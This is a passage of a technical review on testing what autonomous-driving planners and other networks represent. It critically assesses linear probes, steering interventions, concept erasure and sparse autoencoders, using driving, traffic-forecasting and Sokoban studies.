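The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, but a probe's weights can also create it. If a feature is always 0 in the training frames, the probe's weight on that feature doesn't affect its training error. Without a penalty on large weights, that weight keeps its random starting value, so steering along the probe's direction moves the dormant feature away from 0.

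Steering along a probe's direction can also change the plan by altering a correlated feature. Suppose a policy brakes only because the car is already slowing, and a probe for red lights puts a weight of 0.8 on the light feature and 0.6 on the slowing feature. Steering with α = 2 raises the slowing feature by 1.2, so the car brakes harder even though the policy never uses the light.

Even LEACE, the most careful linear erasure method, can make a policy look as if it uses a feature that it ignores. Suppose 300 of 1,000 frames show a red light, and the car is already slowing in 270 of those and in 90 of the others. Let *h*₁ be 1 for a red light and *h*₂ be 1 when the car is slowing, and let the policy brake with a force equal to *h*₂. To hide the light from linear probes, LEACE has to give *h*₂ the same average in frames with and without a red light. It lowers *h*₂ from 1 to 0.46 on frames where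 the car is slowing at a red light and raises it to 1.23 on the other slowing frames. The car then brakes less than half as hard at red lights, even though the policy doesn't use *h*₁.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts erasing a fact across a whole dataset with erasing it separately within groups that share a task label. In this example, *h*₂ is constant among slowing frames and among non-slowing frames, so erasing the light separately within each group would leave *h*₂ unchanged.

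### How much damage is due to the fact itself?

Removing many directions harms a network regardless of what they encode. Elazar and colleagues measured this effect by removing the same number of random directions from BERT's final layer, which has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, the model identified about 94% of words correctly from this layer.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct afterwards | Words correct after random removal |
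|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The collapse after removing grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. The result for part of speech is much stronger evidence of use. For the start of a phrase, probe accuracy was well above the 59% achieved by always guessing the same answer, yet removing the information did no harm. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal.

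As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its output layer. This should restore accuracy if only the label was lost. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment with both the older method, which removed 360 dimensions, and LEACE, which removed 17. Erasure had its largest effect at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE, so a researcher who used only the older method would have looked for the use of grammar in the wrong part of the model.

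### Steering traffic forecasts

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, applied steering to models that forecast traffic but don't drive a car. They studied three transformers (Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR) that receive the past motion of road users, a map and the state of traffic lights, and predict six possible future paths for each road user they forecast.

Taş and Wagner sorted motion into classes. Speed, for example, was low (below 25 km/h), moderate, high (above 50 km/h) or backwards, and direction was left, straight, right or stationary. They trained linear probes to predict these classes from the hidden states. In RedMotion, the speed probe reached 94.5% accuracy on Waymo's motion data and 75.3% on the Argoverse 2 dataset, where always answering "low" would score roughly 62% and 53%, respectively. Direction probes on the Waymo data reached about 80% early in training. But the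 models receive past speed and orientation as inputs, and the paper doesn't report how well probes on those raw inputs would do, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models learned.

The "control vector" for speed is the main direction of the differences between the hidden states of slow and fast road users. The control vector for direction is built the same way and runs from left turns to right turns. A multiple τ of the vector is then added to the hidden states for every past time step.

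The forecasts changed smoothly with τ. Setting τ to −50 slowed the forecast motion by about 50% when using a speed vector refined with a sparse autoencoder. For speed changes of up to 50% in either direction, a straight line explained 98.4% of the variation in speed, compared with 96.9% for the unrefined vector. In one example, the faster forecast also took a different route that still followed the lanes.

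The direction vector had less predictable effects. When Taş and Wagner applied the left-turn control to a car that was turning left, the model forecast that the car would speed up. When they applied a strong right-turn control to the same car, the model forecast that it would stay where it was instead of turning right. They suggest that the vector cancelled the left turn in the car's recorded past, so the car appeared to have been standing still.

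It is also unclear what the speed vector represents. It lies only 11.5° from the acceleration vector and 10.9° from a vector that runs from pedestrians to vehicles. A step along the speed vector is therefore almost the same as a step from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" (the cosine of 10.9° is 0.98). A faster forecast could mean that the model treats the road user as faster, as accelerating, or as more like a car.

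Steering was much less effective on Argoverse 2. The speed vector slowed the forecasts by at most 3%, and a straight line explained only 27.5% of the variation. Taş and Wagner see this as supporting their view that steering needs features a probe can separate well. But the comparison involves one model on two datasets, which differ in many other ways.

They also tried a practical use of steering, on Waymo test data altered so that all future motion was about half as fast. This change raised RedMotion's average position error to 3.27 metres, and steering with τ = −50 reduced it to 1.17 metres. But they knew the size of the slowdown and chose τ to match it. They also didn't compare steering with halving the speed of the original forecasts, which might have worked as well.

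The smooth response in both directions is good evidence that the models use something along the speed vector, because random damage would be unlikely to lower the forecast speeds at one setting and raise them at the opposite one. Taş and Wagner do not report results for random vectors of the same length, which would have tested this directly. Speed is also an easy case, since any forecaster has to use a vehicle's past speed. It is harder to determine whether a driving policy uses a forecast of another vehicle.

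### Changing an agent's plan in a puzzle

The template for testing this on a driving policy came from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which side, and whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction.

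They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To change the agent's plan, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the features of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the features of the square where the long route begins. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with random vectors of similar length.

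| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are convincing because they measure what the agent did, and because an agent with scrambled features would rarely do the specific thing required. Random vectors still succeeded in up to a third of cases, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent less likely to take it. Their success also varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 points across five sets of random vectors. The 56% for boxes at layer 1 is less impressive in light of this comparison. Bush and colleagues also made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so the levels are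 less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

### Changing what a driving policy predicts about another car

Jeon and colleagues adapted this method to their behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies and to SMART, the traffic simulator. They chose another vehicle in the scene and a grid cell *l* where they wanted the network to expect it. They then changed that vehicle's 128 features *g* in an earlier layer:

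*g*′ = *g* + (α/4) × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄).

Each *w* is the probe's weight vector for cell *l* at one of four horizons, from one to four seconds ahead. The researchers ran the changed features through the network and used another probe, on a later layer, to read where the policy planned to drive its own car.

In most cases they moved the other vehicle's predicted path so that it conflicted with the car's plan, and checked whether the plan adapted. In the rest, which they call recovery cases, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved.

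| Desired change in the plan | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Speed up | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| Slow down | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Recover from a wrong prediction | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Total reported | 36 of 59 | 37 of 58 | 40 of 64 |

(The rows for SMART add up to 41 of 63, so the paper contains a small counting error.)

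The plan changed as desired in a little over 60% of cases for each model. Jeon and colleagues conclude that predictions about other vehicles causally affect the plan, and that correcting a wrong prediction can make the plan safer. The results show that changing another vehicle's features affects the features of the policy's own car, but they are weaker evidence about driving.

The main weakness is that the test also uses a probe to measure the outcome, so the decoded plan could change while the policy's action stays the same. In the two-number example, changing *h*₂ likewise changes the probe's output but not the braking. Jeon and colleagues do not report the actions the policies would have taken or let the policies drive with the changed features. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues reported the agent's actions and let it play with the changed features.

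The plan probe can also miss real changes because its 12.5-metre cells are coarse. This could explain some of the 11 failed attempts to make the behaviour-cloning policy speed up, in which the decoded plan often did not move.

The added direction is uncertain because it comes from a probe whose F1 for other vehicles was below 10% in the behaviour-cloning policy. Adding it always raises the probe's score for the chosen cell, but the later layers may not process the change as a vehicle in a new place.

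Jeon and colleagues report no success rate for random directions. In the appendix, they show five recovery cases where they also tried a random cell instead of the correct one. In two, the plan didn't change. In the other three, it stayed in one place for longer, led to a wrong destination or zigzagged. A change in the plan therefore isn't enough to show that the policy used the new prediction. The plan has to change in the right way, and a few examples can't establish how often wrong predictions cause that by chance.

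The researchers also selected the cases by hand. They labelled 100 scenes for each model and dropped those they considered irrelevant, such as scenes with only one car. The success rates therefore apply to these cases, not to traffic in general. Only 34 cases test recovery, and 20 succeeded. The perfect score for reinforcement learning comes from five cases. A method that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in 20.

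### Designing a convincing test

To find out whether a camera planner uses the colour of a traffic light, it is best to start by changing the input. In CARLA, researchers can change the light in the image from red to green, keep everything else the same, and check whether the planned path gets longer. If it does, the planner uses the light, and a feature intervention that has no effect must have missed a copy of the colour information. If the path never changes, even on frames where the light should determine the plan, the planner doesn't use the light, so there is no use for a feature intervention to detect.

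If the input test succeeds, the next step is to change the features. The researchers should choose the layer, the direction and the strength α on one set of drives, then test them on other drives and report every case. They should also compare the changed features with features from real frames, since an effect that appears only at values the network never produces is poor evidence. Patching from a matched scene helps keep the values realistic, although it can still produce a combination that never occurs, as in the example with the dormant feature.

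One should then compare the effect of the probe's direction with the effects of random directions of the same length. If the probe's direction were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than 19 random directions only 1 time in 20. Random directions may be too easy to beat, though, because many of them barely affect later layers. Directions from probes for other facts, such as the colour of a parked car, are a harder comparison. For erasure, the equivalent is to remove the same number of directions for an unrelated fact.

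The test should change "red" to "green" as well as "green" to "red". A stop after the change to "red" is weak evidence, because many kinds of damage could make a car brake. Damage is much less likely to make the car set off at the right speed and in its lane. The test should also include frames where the light shouldn't matter, such as those with a stopped lorry directly ahead. If the car sets off there too, the direction probably encodes "go" instead of the colour of the light.

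Probes for other facts, such as the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, can show what else the intervention changed. Their readings should be the same as before. After an erasure, the researchers should train a new linear probe and a small nonlinear one on both the erased layer and later layers, to check that the colour is gone and that the network hasn't restored it.

The test should measure how the intervention changes the planner's trajectory or control command, preferably in a closed-loop drive with the intervention active throughout. Shortening the planned trajectory by half a metre in one frame may not affect what the car does at a junction, but a small change repeated ten times a second can determine whether it stops before the line.

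## What do sparse autoencoders find that labelled probes do not?

Probes, and the interventions built on them, start from a property that researchers chose in advance, such as the colour of a traffic light. Belinkov considers this a weakness of probing. Researchers can probe only for labelled properties, and they tend to pick the ones they expect the task to need, which can bias their conclusions.

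Suppose a planner has learned to slow down near anything orange because most orange objects in its training data were construction cones. A probe learns only the directions in the features that help predict its labels, so probes for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights could all score well without revealing this habit.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a set of linear probes without known labels. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features, as a probe does, but its weights are learned by reconstructing the features rather than by predicting a label.

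Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified, and that other methods often work better for known ones. They discuss an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, in which classifiers trained on SAE units did no better than classifiers trained directly on a language model's features. They also point out that units trained to rebuild the features can't contain more information than the features themselves. A researcher who wants to know whether a planner registers red lights should therefore start with a labelled probe. The case for SAEs in driving depends on whether they find something that nobody thought to label.

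### How a TopK autoencoder works

Both of the main driving studies use the TopK design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4. For a feature vector *h*, it works as follows:

1. Subtract a learned offset *b* and multiply by an encoder matrix *E*. This gives one score per unit.
2. Keep the *k* highest scores and set the rest to zero: *z* = TopK(*E*(*h* − *b*)).
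3. Multiply by a decoder matrix *D* and add the offset back: *ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*.
4. Adjust *E*, *D* and *b* to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

With four units and *k* = 2, scores of 3.0, 0.4, 1.5 and −0.2 become 3.0, 0, 1.5 and 0. The rebuilt vector is 3.0 times the first column of *D*, plus 1.5 times the third, plus *b*. Each column of *D* is therefore one unit's direction in the features.

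Older designs kept every positive score and penalized their total, which also shrank the scores of units that should have been strongly active. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active units directly.

Some units, called dead units, never make the top *k*. A unit with a value of zero contributes nothing to the rebuilt vector, so a small change to its weights doesn't change the loss, and training can't improve it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units died when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains the dead units to rebuild the error *h* − *ĥ* left by the active units.

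Gagvani and colleagues used the same auxiliary loss, with a weight of 1/32, on their single-camera planner. They trained one SAE on the query after each of the four transformer blocks, using about 416,000 frames. Of the 384 units in the final block's SAE, 340 were active on at least one of the 106,360 validation frames.

### Recovering the planner's own inputs

Gagvani and colleagues looked for groups of units that tend to be active on the same frames. They excluded 125 units that were active on fewer than 0.5% of frames and one that was active on more than half. They then linked any two of the remaining 258 units whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four groups containing 161 units in total.

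| Units in group | Route instruction in its top 50 frames | Speed, relative to average | Braking, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Straight | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| 36 | Left | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| 34 | Straight | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| 27 | Right | −1.04 | +1.12 |

Speed and braking are in standard deviations. The groups depend somewhat on the threshold. At 0.20, nearly all the units merged into one group, while at 0.40 the same four groups remained but were smaller, and there were also two groups of three units. A different clustering method, which needs no threshold, put 94.3% of the units in the same groups.

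The researchers assigned each frame to its most active group and gave each group the most common route instruction among its frames. This recovered the instruction with 98.3% accuracy. They describe the result as unsupervised. The groups were formed without labels, but matching them to instructions required labels.

The 98.3% average accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the route instruction is an input to the planner, and the SAE shows only that this instruction is still in the query after the last block. Speed, which separates the two straight groups, is also an input. Accuracies of 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right can average 98.3% only if between 78% and 89% of frames are labelled straight, so always answering "straight" would score in that range. For right turns, the groups predicted the wrong instruction in 14% of frames, even though the planner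 had received the correct one.

To see how much the units depend on the camera, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three route instructions and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at 6 m/s. They then calculated how much of the variation in the units was due to each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
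| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Instruction and history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with instruction, history or both | 18.5% |

The combinations matter because the right response to an image can depend on the instruction. For example, a blocked side road on the left affects only a car that has to turn left. In total, the image contributed to about a third of the variation, so the units don't merely copy the other inputs.

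These shares describe the experiment more than they describe normal driving. Every image was paired equally often with each instruction, and equally often with a stopped and a moving car. In recorded traffic, most instructions are "straight" and the motion history fits the scene. Some of the artificial pairs, such as a car moving at 6 m/s into the back of a stationary queue, hardly ever occur. The image's share also does not identify what the units respond to in the image, since a unit that responded to brightness would add to it too.

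### Edited images and steered units

Gagvani and colleagues next changed only the images, keeping the other inputs the same. A vision-language model proposed one edit per scene, and an image generator carried it out. They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. Among these, 193 had a green light changed to red, 145 had an added pedestrian and 46 had an added stop sign. In one example, turning the lights red strongly changed a few units and switched the plan from driving on to a full stop.

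That example is good evidence that the planner uses traffic lights, at least in that scene, but weaker evidence that any unit represents a red light. As with probes on matched images, a unit whose activation rises when the light turns red may instead represent the decision to stop. Edits that leave the plan unchanged could distinguish these possibilities. The researchers made some of these edits, such as adding a pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path, but listed them among the method's failures and concentrated on edits that should make the car stop. If a "pedestrian" unit's activation also rose for the pedestrian on the pavement, that would be much stronger evidence that the unit represents pedestrians.

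The edits are also imperfect. In one published failure, the image generator added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars.

The researchers then steered the units one at a time by raising a unit's value, decoding the result back into a query, and letting the planner produce and score new trajectories. For each unit that responded strongly to an edit, they compared how much the edit changed the unit with how much raising the unit changed the braking. If a red light raises a unit and the planner uses that unit to stop, raising it directly should increase the braking.

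The signs matched in 61% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation was 0.172, so a unit's response to the edits accounts for only 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. If the cases were independent, distinguishing this correlation from zero at the usual 5% level would take about 130 of them. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some units respond to visible changes without affecting braking much.

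Language models show a similar mismatch. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored units separately for how well they track the input and how well they push the output towards a related word. Units rarely scored high on both. Steering worked two to three times better when it used only units that had a clear effect on the output. The driving planner's units may therefore still be useful for steering despite the weak match, but a researcher can't predict what a unit will do from the scenes that activate it.

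Some units in the planner had large and orderly effects. Raising unit 137 increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and consistently across the 64 scenes where the unit was most active. But unit 137 was the best of 340 units at increasing braking, and the researchers don't report how much the best of 340 random directions would have increased it.

### Choosing a better trajectory

The planner's error comes largely from choosing the wrong one of its 50 candidate trajectories, so Gagvani and colleagues trained a small adapter network to correct the candidates' scores. The adapter receives the SAE units, a candidate trajectory and its original score, and predicts the error in that score. The rest of the planner stays frozen. The adapter reduced the average position error of the chosen trajectory by 3.44%.

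One control adapter received the original query instead of the SAE units. The other had an encoder the same size as the SAE's, which started from random weights and was trained with the adapter.

| Input to the adapter | Reduction in position error | Average rank of the chosen trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | – | 16.7 |
| Original query | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Encoder trained with the adapter | 2.86% | 16.1 |
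| SAE units | 3.44% | 15.6 |

The controls show that most of the gain comes from having an adapter at all. The SAE adapter reduced the planner's average error of 1.40 metres by about 4.8 centimetres, and the adapter with the original query reduced it by about 3.8. The difference of about one centimetre can't be due to extra information, because the SAE computes its units from the query. At most, the units present the same information in a form that is easier to learn from. The results don't include the spread across training runs, so the difference could also be noise.

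All of these results are open-loop, which matters more than usual here because much of the variation in the units comes from the car's motion. If raising a unit made the car brake, the slower motion would enter the next query and could change the same units again. A small effect could grow over a few seconds or cancel itself out, and a test on single frames can't show which.

### From units to driving scores

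In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied SAEs to iPad and GTRS, two planners that rate candidate trajectories. A combination of six versions of GTRS (*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, 2025) won a planning challenge. GTRS has a separate output, or scoring head, for each part of the NAVSIM score, including progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. iPad predicts only the overall score, so it is easier to trace a unit to a particular part of the score in GTRS.

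Motzkus and Bernhard chose the vector just before the scoring heads because they wanted a layer that summarises the whole scene, is used by the planner for its scores, and is small enough to analyse. The planner computes one such vector for every candidate trajectory, so the units describe a scene together with one possible path through it. The same scene can therefore activate different units for a left turn and for a straight path.

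They compared three designs on GTRS. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the features from its first few units alone, then from increasingly larger sets, which encourages the early units to represent general things. In an archetypal SAE, every direction is a weighted average of real feature vectors. The table shows GTRS's driving score, from 0 to 1, when the rebuilt vector replaced the original.

| Design | Units (active at once) | Dead units | Variation rebuilt | Probing score | Driving score |
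|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 (16) | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.82 | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 (32) | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.85 | 0.418 |
| TopK, chosen | 256 (64) | 0% | 99.5% | 0.91 | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 (128) | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.90 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 256 (64) | 23.8% | 99.0% | 0.88 | 0.494 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 (128) | 16.3% | 87.3% | 0.44 | 0.151 |

The many dead units in the Matryoshka version are not unique to driving. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to dead units on artificial data when only a few units are allowed to be active.

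The driving score doesn't closely follow reconstruction quality. Going from 64 to 128 units improved the reconstruction but lowered the driving score by 0.067. The version with 1,024 units scored higher than the unmodified planner, which scored 0.524, although improving the driving was not the aim.

The probing score is meant to detect dictionaries that memorise drives. Motzkus and Bernhard trained linear probes on the units to predict the driving command, the car's speed and acceleration, and which recording the frame came from. They combined the results as

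0.5*F* + 0.5*R*² − 0.2 × max(0, *a* − *a*₀),

where *F* is the macro F1 for the command, *R*² measures the prediction of speed and acceleration, *a* is the accuracy in naming the recording, and *a*₀ is chance. For the first two parts, they tested on whole recordings that the probes had not trained on. The last part lowers the score if the units reveal which recording a frame belongs to, because such units may stand for particular streets instead of anything general.

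The penalty is mild. The first two parts of the score can add up to at most 1, so the chosen dictionary could score 0.91 even if its units identified the recording with an accuracy as much as 45 percentage points above chance. The score also rewards units for preserving the command, speed and acceleration, which are all inputs to the planner, so a dictionary could score well and still represent pedestrians badly. Motzkus and Bernhard used labelled probes to choose between dictionaries, so even this unsupervised method depended partly on what they expected to find.

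### The car ahead and the traffic light

To connect units to scoring heads, Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated the effect of each unit with a method called attribution patching. If *f* is the output of a head and *z̄*ᵢ is the average value of unit *i*, the estimate is

(∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ) × (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*ᵢ).

If raising a unit by 1 would raise the head's output by 0.2, and the unit is at 3 while its average is 1, its estimated contribution is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. This estimate is quick to compute for all units at once, but it assumes that the head responds linearly. The researchers therefore set each of the units with the largest estimates to its average and measured how much the head's output changed. They kept the connections whose effect exceeded a set fraction of the largest effect on the same head.

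The researchers examined a group of units that are active when another vehicle is directly ahead. These units affected every scoring head. The units influenced the collision heads much more strongly when the candidate trajectories were likely to hit the vehicle in front, as they should in a sensible planner.

Unit 58 also influenced the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard explain this by a correlation in the data, since a car close in front often means a queue at a junction. The planner's score for compliance with the light would then depend partly on whether another car is present. Labelled probes would probably have missed this. A researcher could have trained one probe for a car ahead and another for the light, and found that the network encodes both, without thinking to check whether the first affects the score for the second.

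The name "car ahead" may be too simple. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when an SAE has fewer units than there are features to represent, and those features are correlated, a unit that mostly represents one feature also takes on part of another. This happens because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. In language models, the effect was much worse in dictionaries of about 4,000 units or fewer. The GTRS dictionary has 256, though a driving planner may also have far fewer features to represent. If unit 58 contains some of the direction for "red light", its influence on the traffic-light head could be partly legitimate. Images of a car ahead with and without a light would help to decide between the two explanations.

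The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers compared each connection with the largest one on the same head, so every head keeps at least one connection, even if nothing affects that head much. They also computed the connections from only the ten frames that activated each unit most.

### Switching off three units

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three units to zero on every frame. They picked unit 177, which had a negative influence on several heads, and units 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it.

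| Version of GTRS | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.524 |
| With the 256-unit SAE | 0.496 |
| With the 256-unit SAE, three units suppressed | 0.593 |
| With a 1,024-unit SAE, nothing suppressed | 0.552 |

The gain was 0.096 over the planner with the SAE and 0.069 over the unmodified planner. The second figure is the better measure of improvement, because inserting the SAE had made the planner worse. Even 0.069 is not much larger than the changes from inserting different dictionaries without suppressing anything. Inserting the 1,024-unit dictionary alone produced a gain of 0.028.

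The parts of the score show what changed in the driving.

| Part of the score | With SAE | Three units suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The car became more cautious, and the scoring formula favours caution. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the score as a product of checks for collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and traffic lights, multiplied by a weighted average in which progress has a weight of 5/16. In a scene that passes all the checks, losing 0.1 of progress lowers the score by 0.031, whereas a plan that leaves the road scores zero. It would therefore be fair to compare the suppression with giving progress less weight when choosing a trajectory,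 which needs no autoencoder. Comparing it with suppressing three random units would also be useful, but Motzkus and Bernhard report neither comparison.

The paper describes the result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM only simulates each finished plan, in traffic that doesn't react to it, so the planner never has to respond to the results of its own driving.

The experiment also made little use of interpretation. Motzkus and Bernhard chose units 177, 59 and 71 for their effect on the scores and do not report what the units represent. An engineer who deployed this change would know that three directions in the features were harmful on NAVSIM, but not which situations those directions handle.

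### How a unit gets its name

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows that naming a unit from its most active examples can mislead. The examples that most activated one neuron strongly suggested song titles in one set of sentences, but had nothing to do with them in sentences from Wikipedia.

People also find patterns for directions chosen at random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a control from the BERT experiment in which annotators looked for a shared pattern in the strongest examples for each direction. They found one for 80% of the network's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. Strong examples for any direction tend to resemble each other, so a convincing set of pictures doesn't show that the network uses that direction.

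Driving data makes it harder to name a unit correctly from the frames that activate it most strongly. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that NAVSIM contains several frames from each recording and repeated visits to the same places. A unit's ten strongest frames could all show the same junction on the same afternoon, and a researcher might call the unit "yellow lane markings" when it represents that junction.

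Motzkus and Bernhard also trace a unit's activity back to the pixels that contributed to it. In one scene, this linked two units to the vehicle ahead at two different moments. But they warn that the resulting pixel maps can mislead, especially for GTRS, whose image network produces strong signals in the middle of the image regardless of the unit. A car directly ahead is also often in the middle of the image.

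Researchers also remove inputs and look for autoencoder units that change. In iPad, removing the rear camera changed none of them, and the researchers found no sign that the camera affected the output. This finding was surprising and useful, but comparing the planner's original features with and without the camera could also have revealed it.

Good scores on the standard tests don't guarantee that the units are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal SAEs on language models with versions in which they fixed some weights at random values or kept them close to random. The normal SAEs scored 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the units, and the restricted ones scored 0.87. On a test of targeted edits, the restricted ones scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72. Neither driving study reports such a baseline.

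Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. The TopK design did best, but it recovered only 43% of the directions while reconstructing 71% of the variation in the data. Nearly all the directions it missed were rare. This is a serious weakness for driving, because the few frames that show a child running into the road add very little to the reconstruction loss over hundreds of thousands of frames. Labelled probes have the advantage here, since a researcher can collect or simulate as many examples of a rare hazard as the probe needs.

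To check the name given to a unit, a researcher has to look beyond the frames that activate it most strongly. Suppose all 50 of a unit's top frames show a red light, but the unit is active on 5,000 frames and only 1,500 of those show one. Its precision as a red-light detector is 30%, and "waiting at a junction" might describe it better. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well on a common test because it covered every case in which the unit was active, although it also covered many in which the unit was inactive.

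Measuring a unit's precision and recall still requires the researcher to label frames, but for a fact they found through the SAE. They can use the same labels to train a linear probe on the original features. If the probe predicts the fact much better than the unit does, the unit captures only part of what the network encodes about it, and suppressing the unit would leave the rest in place.
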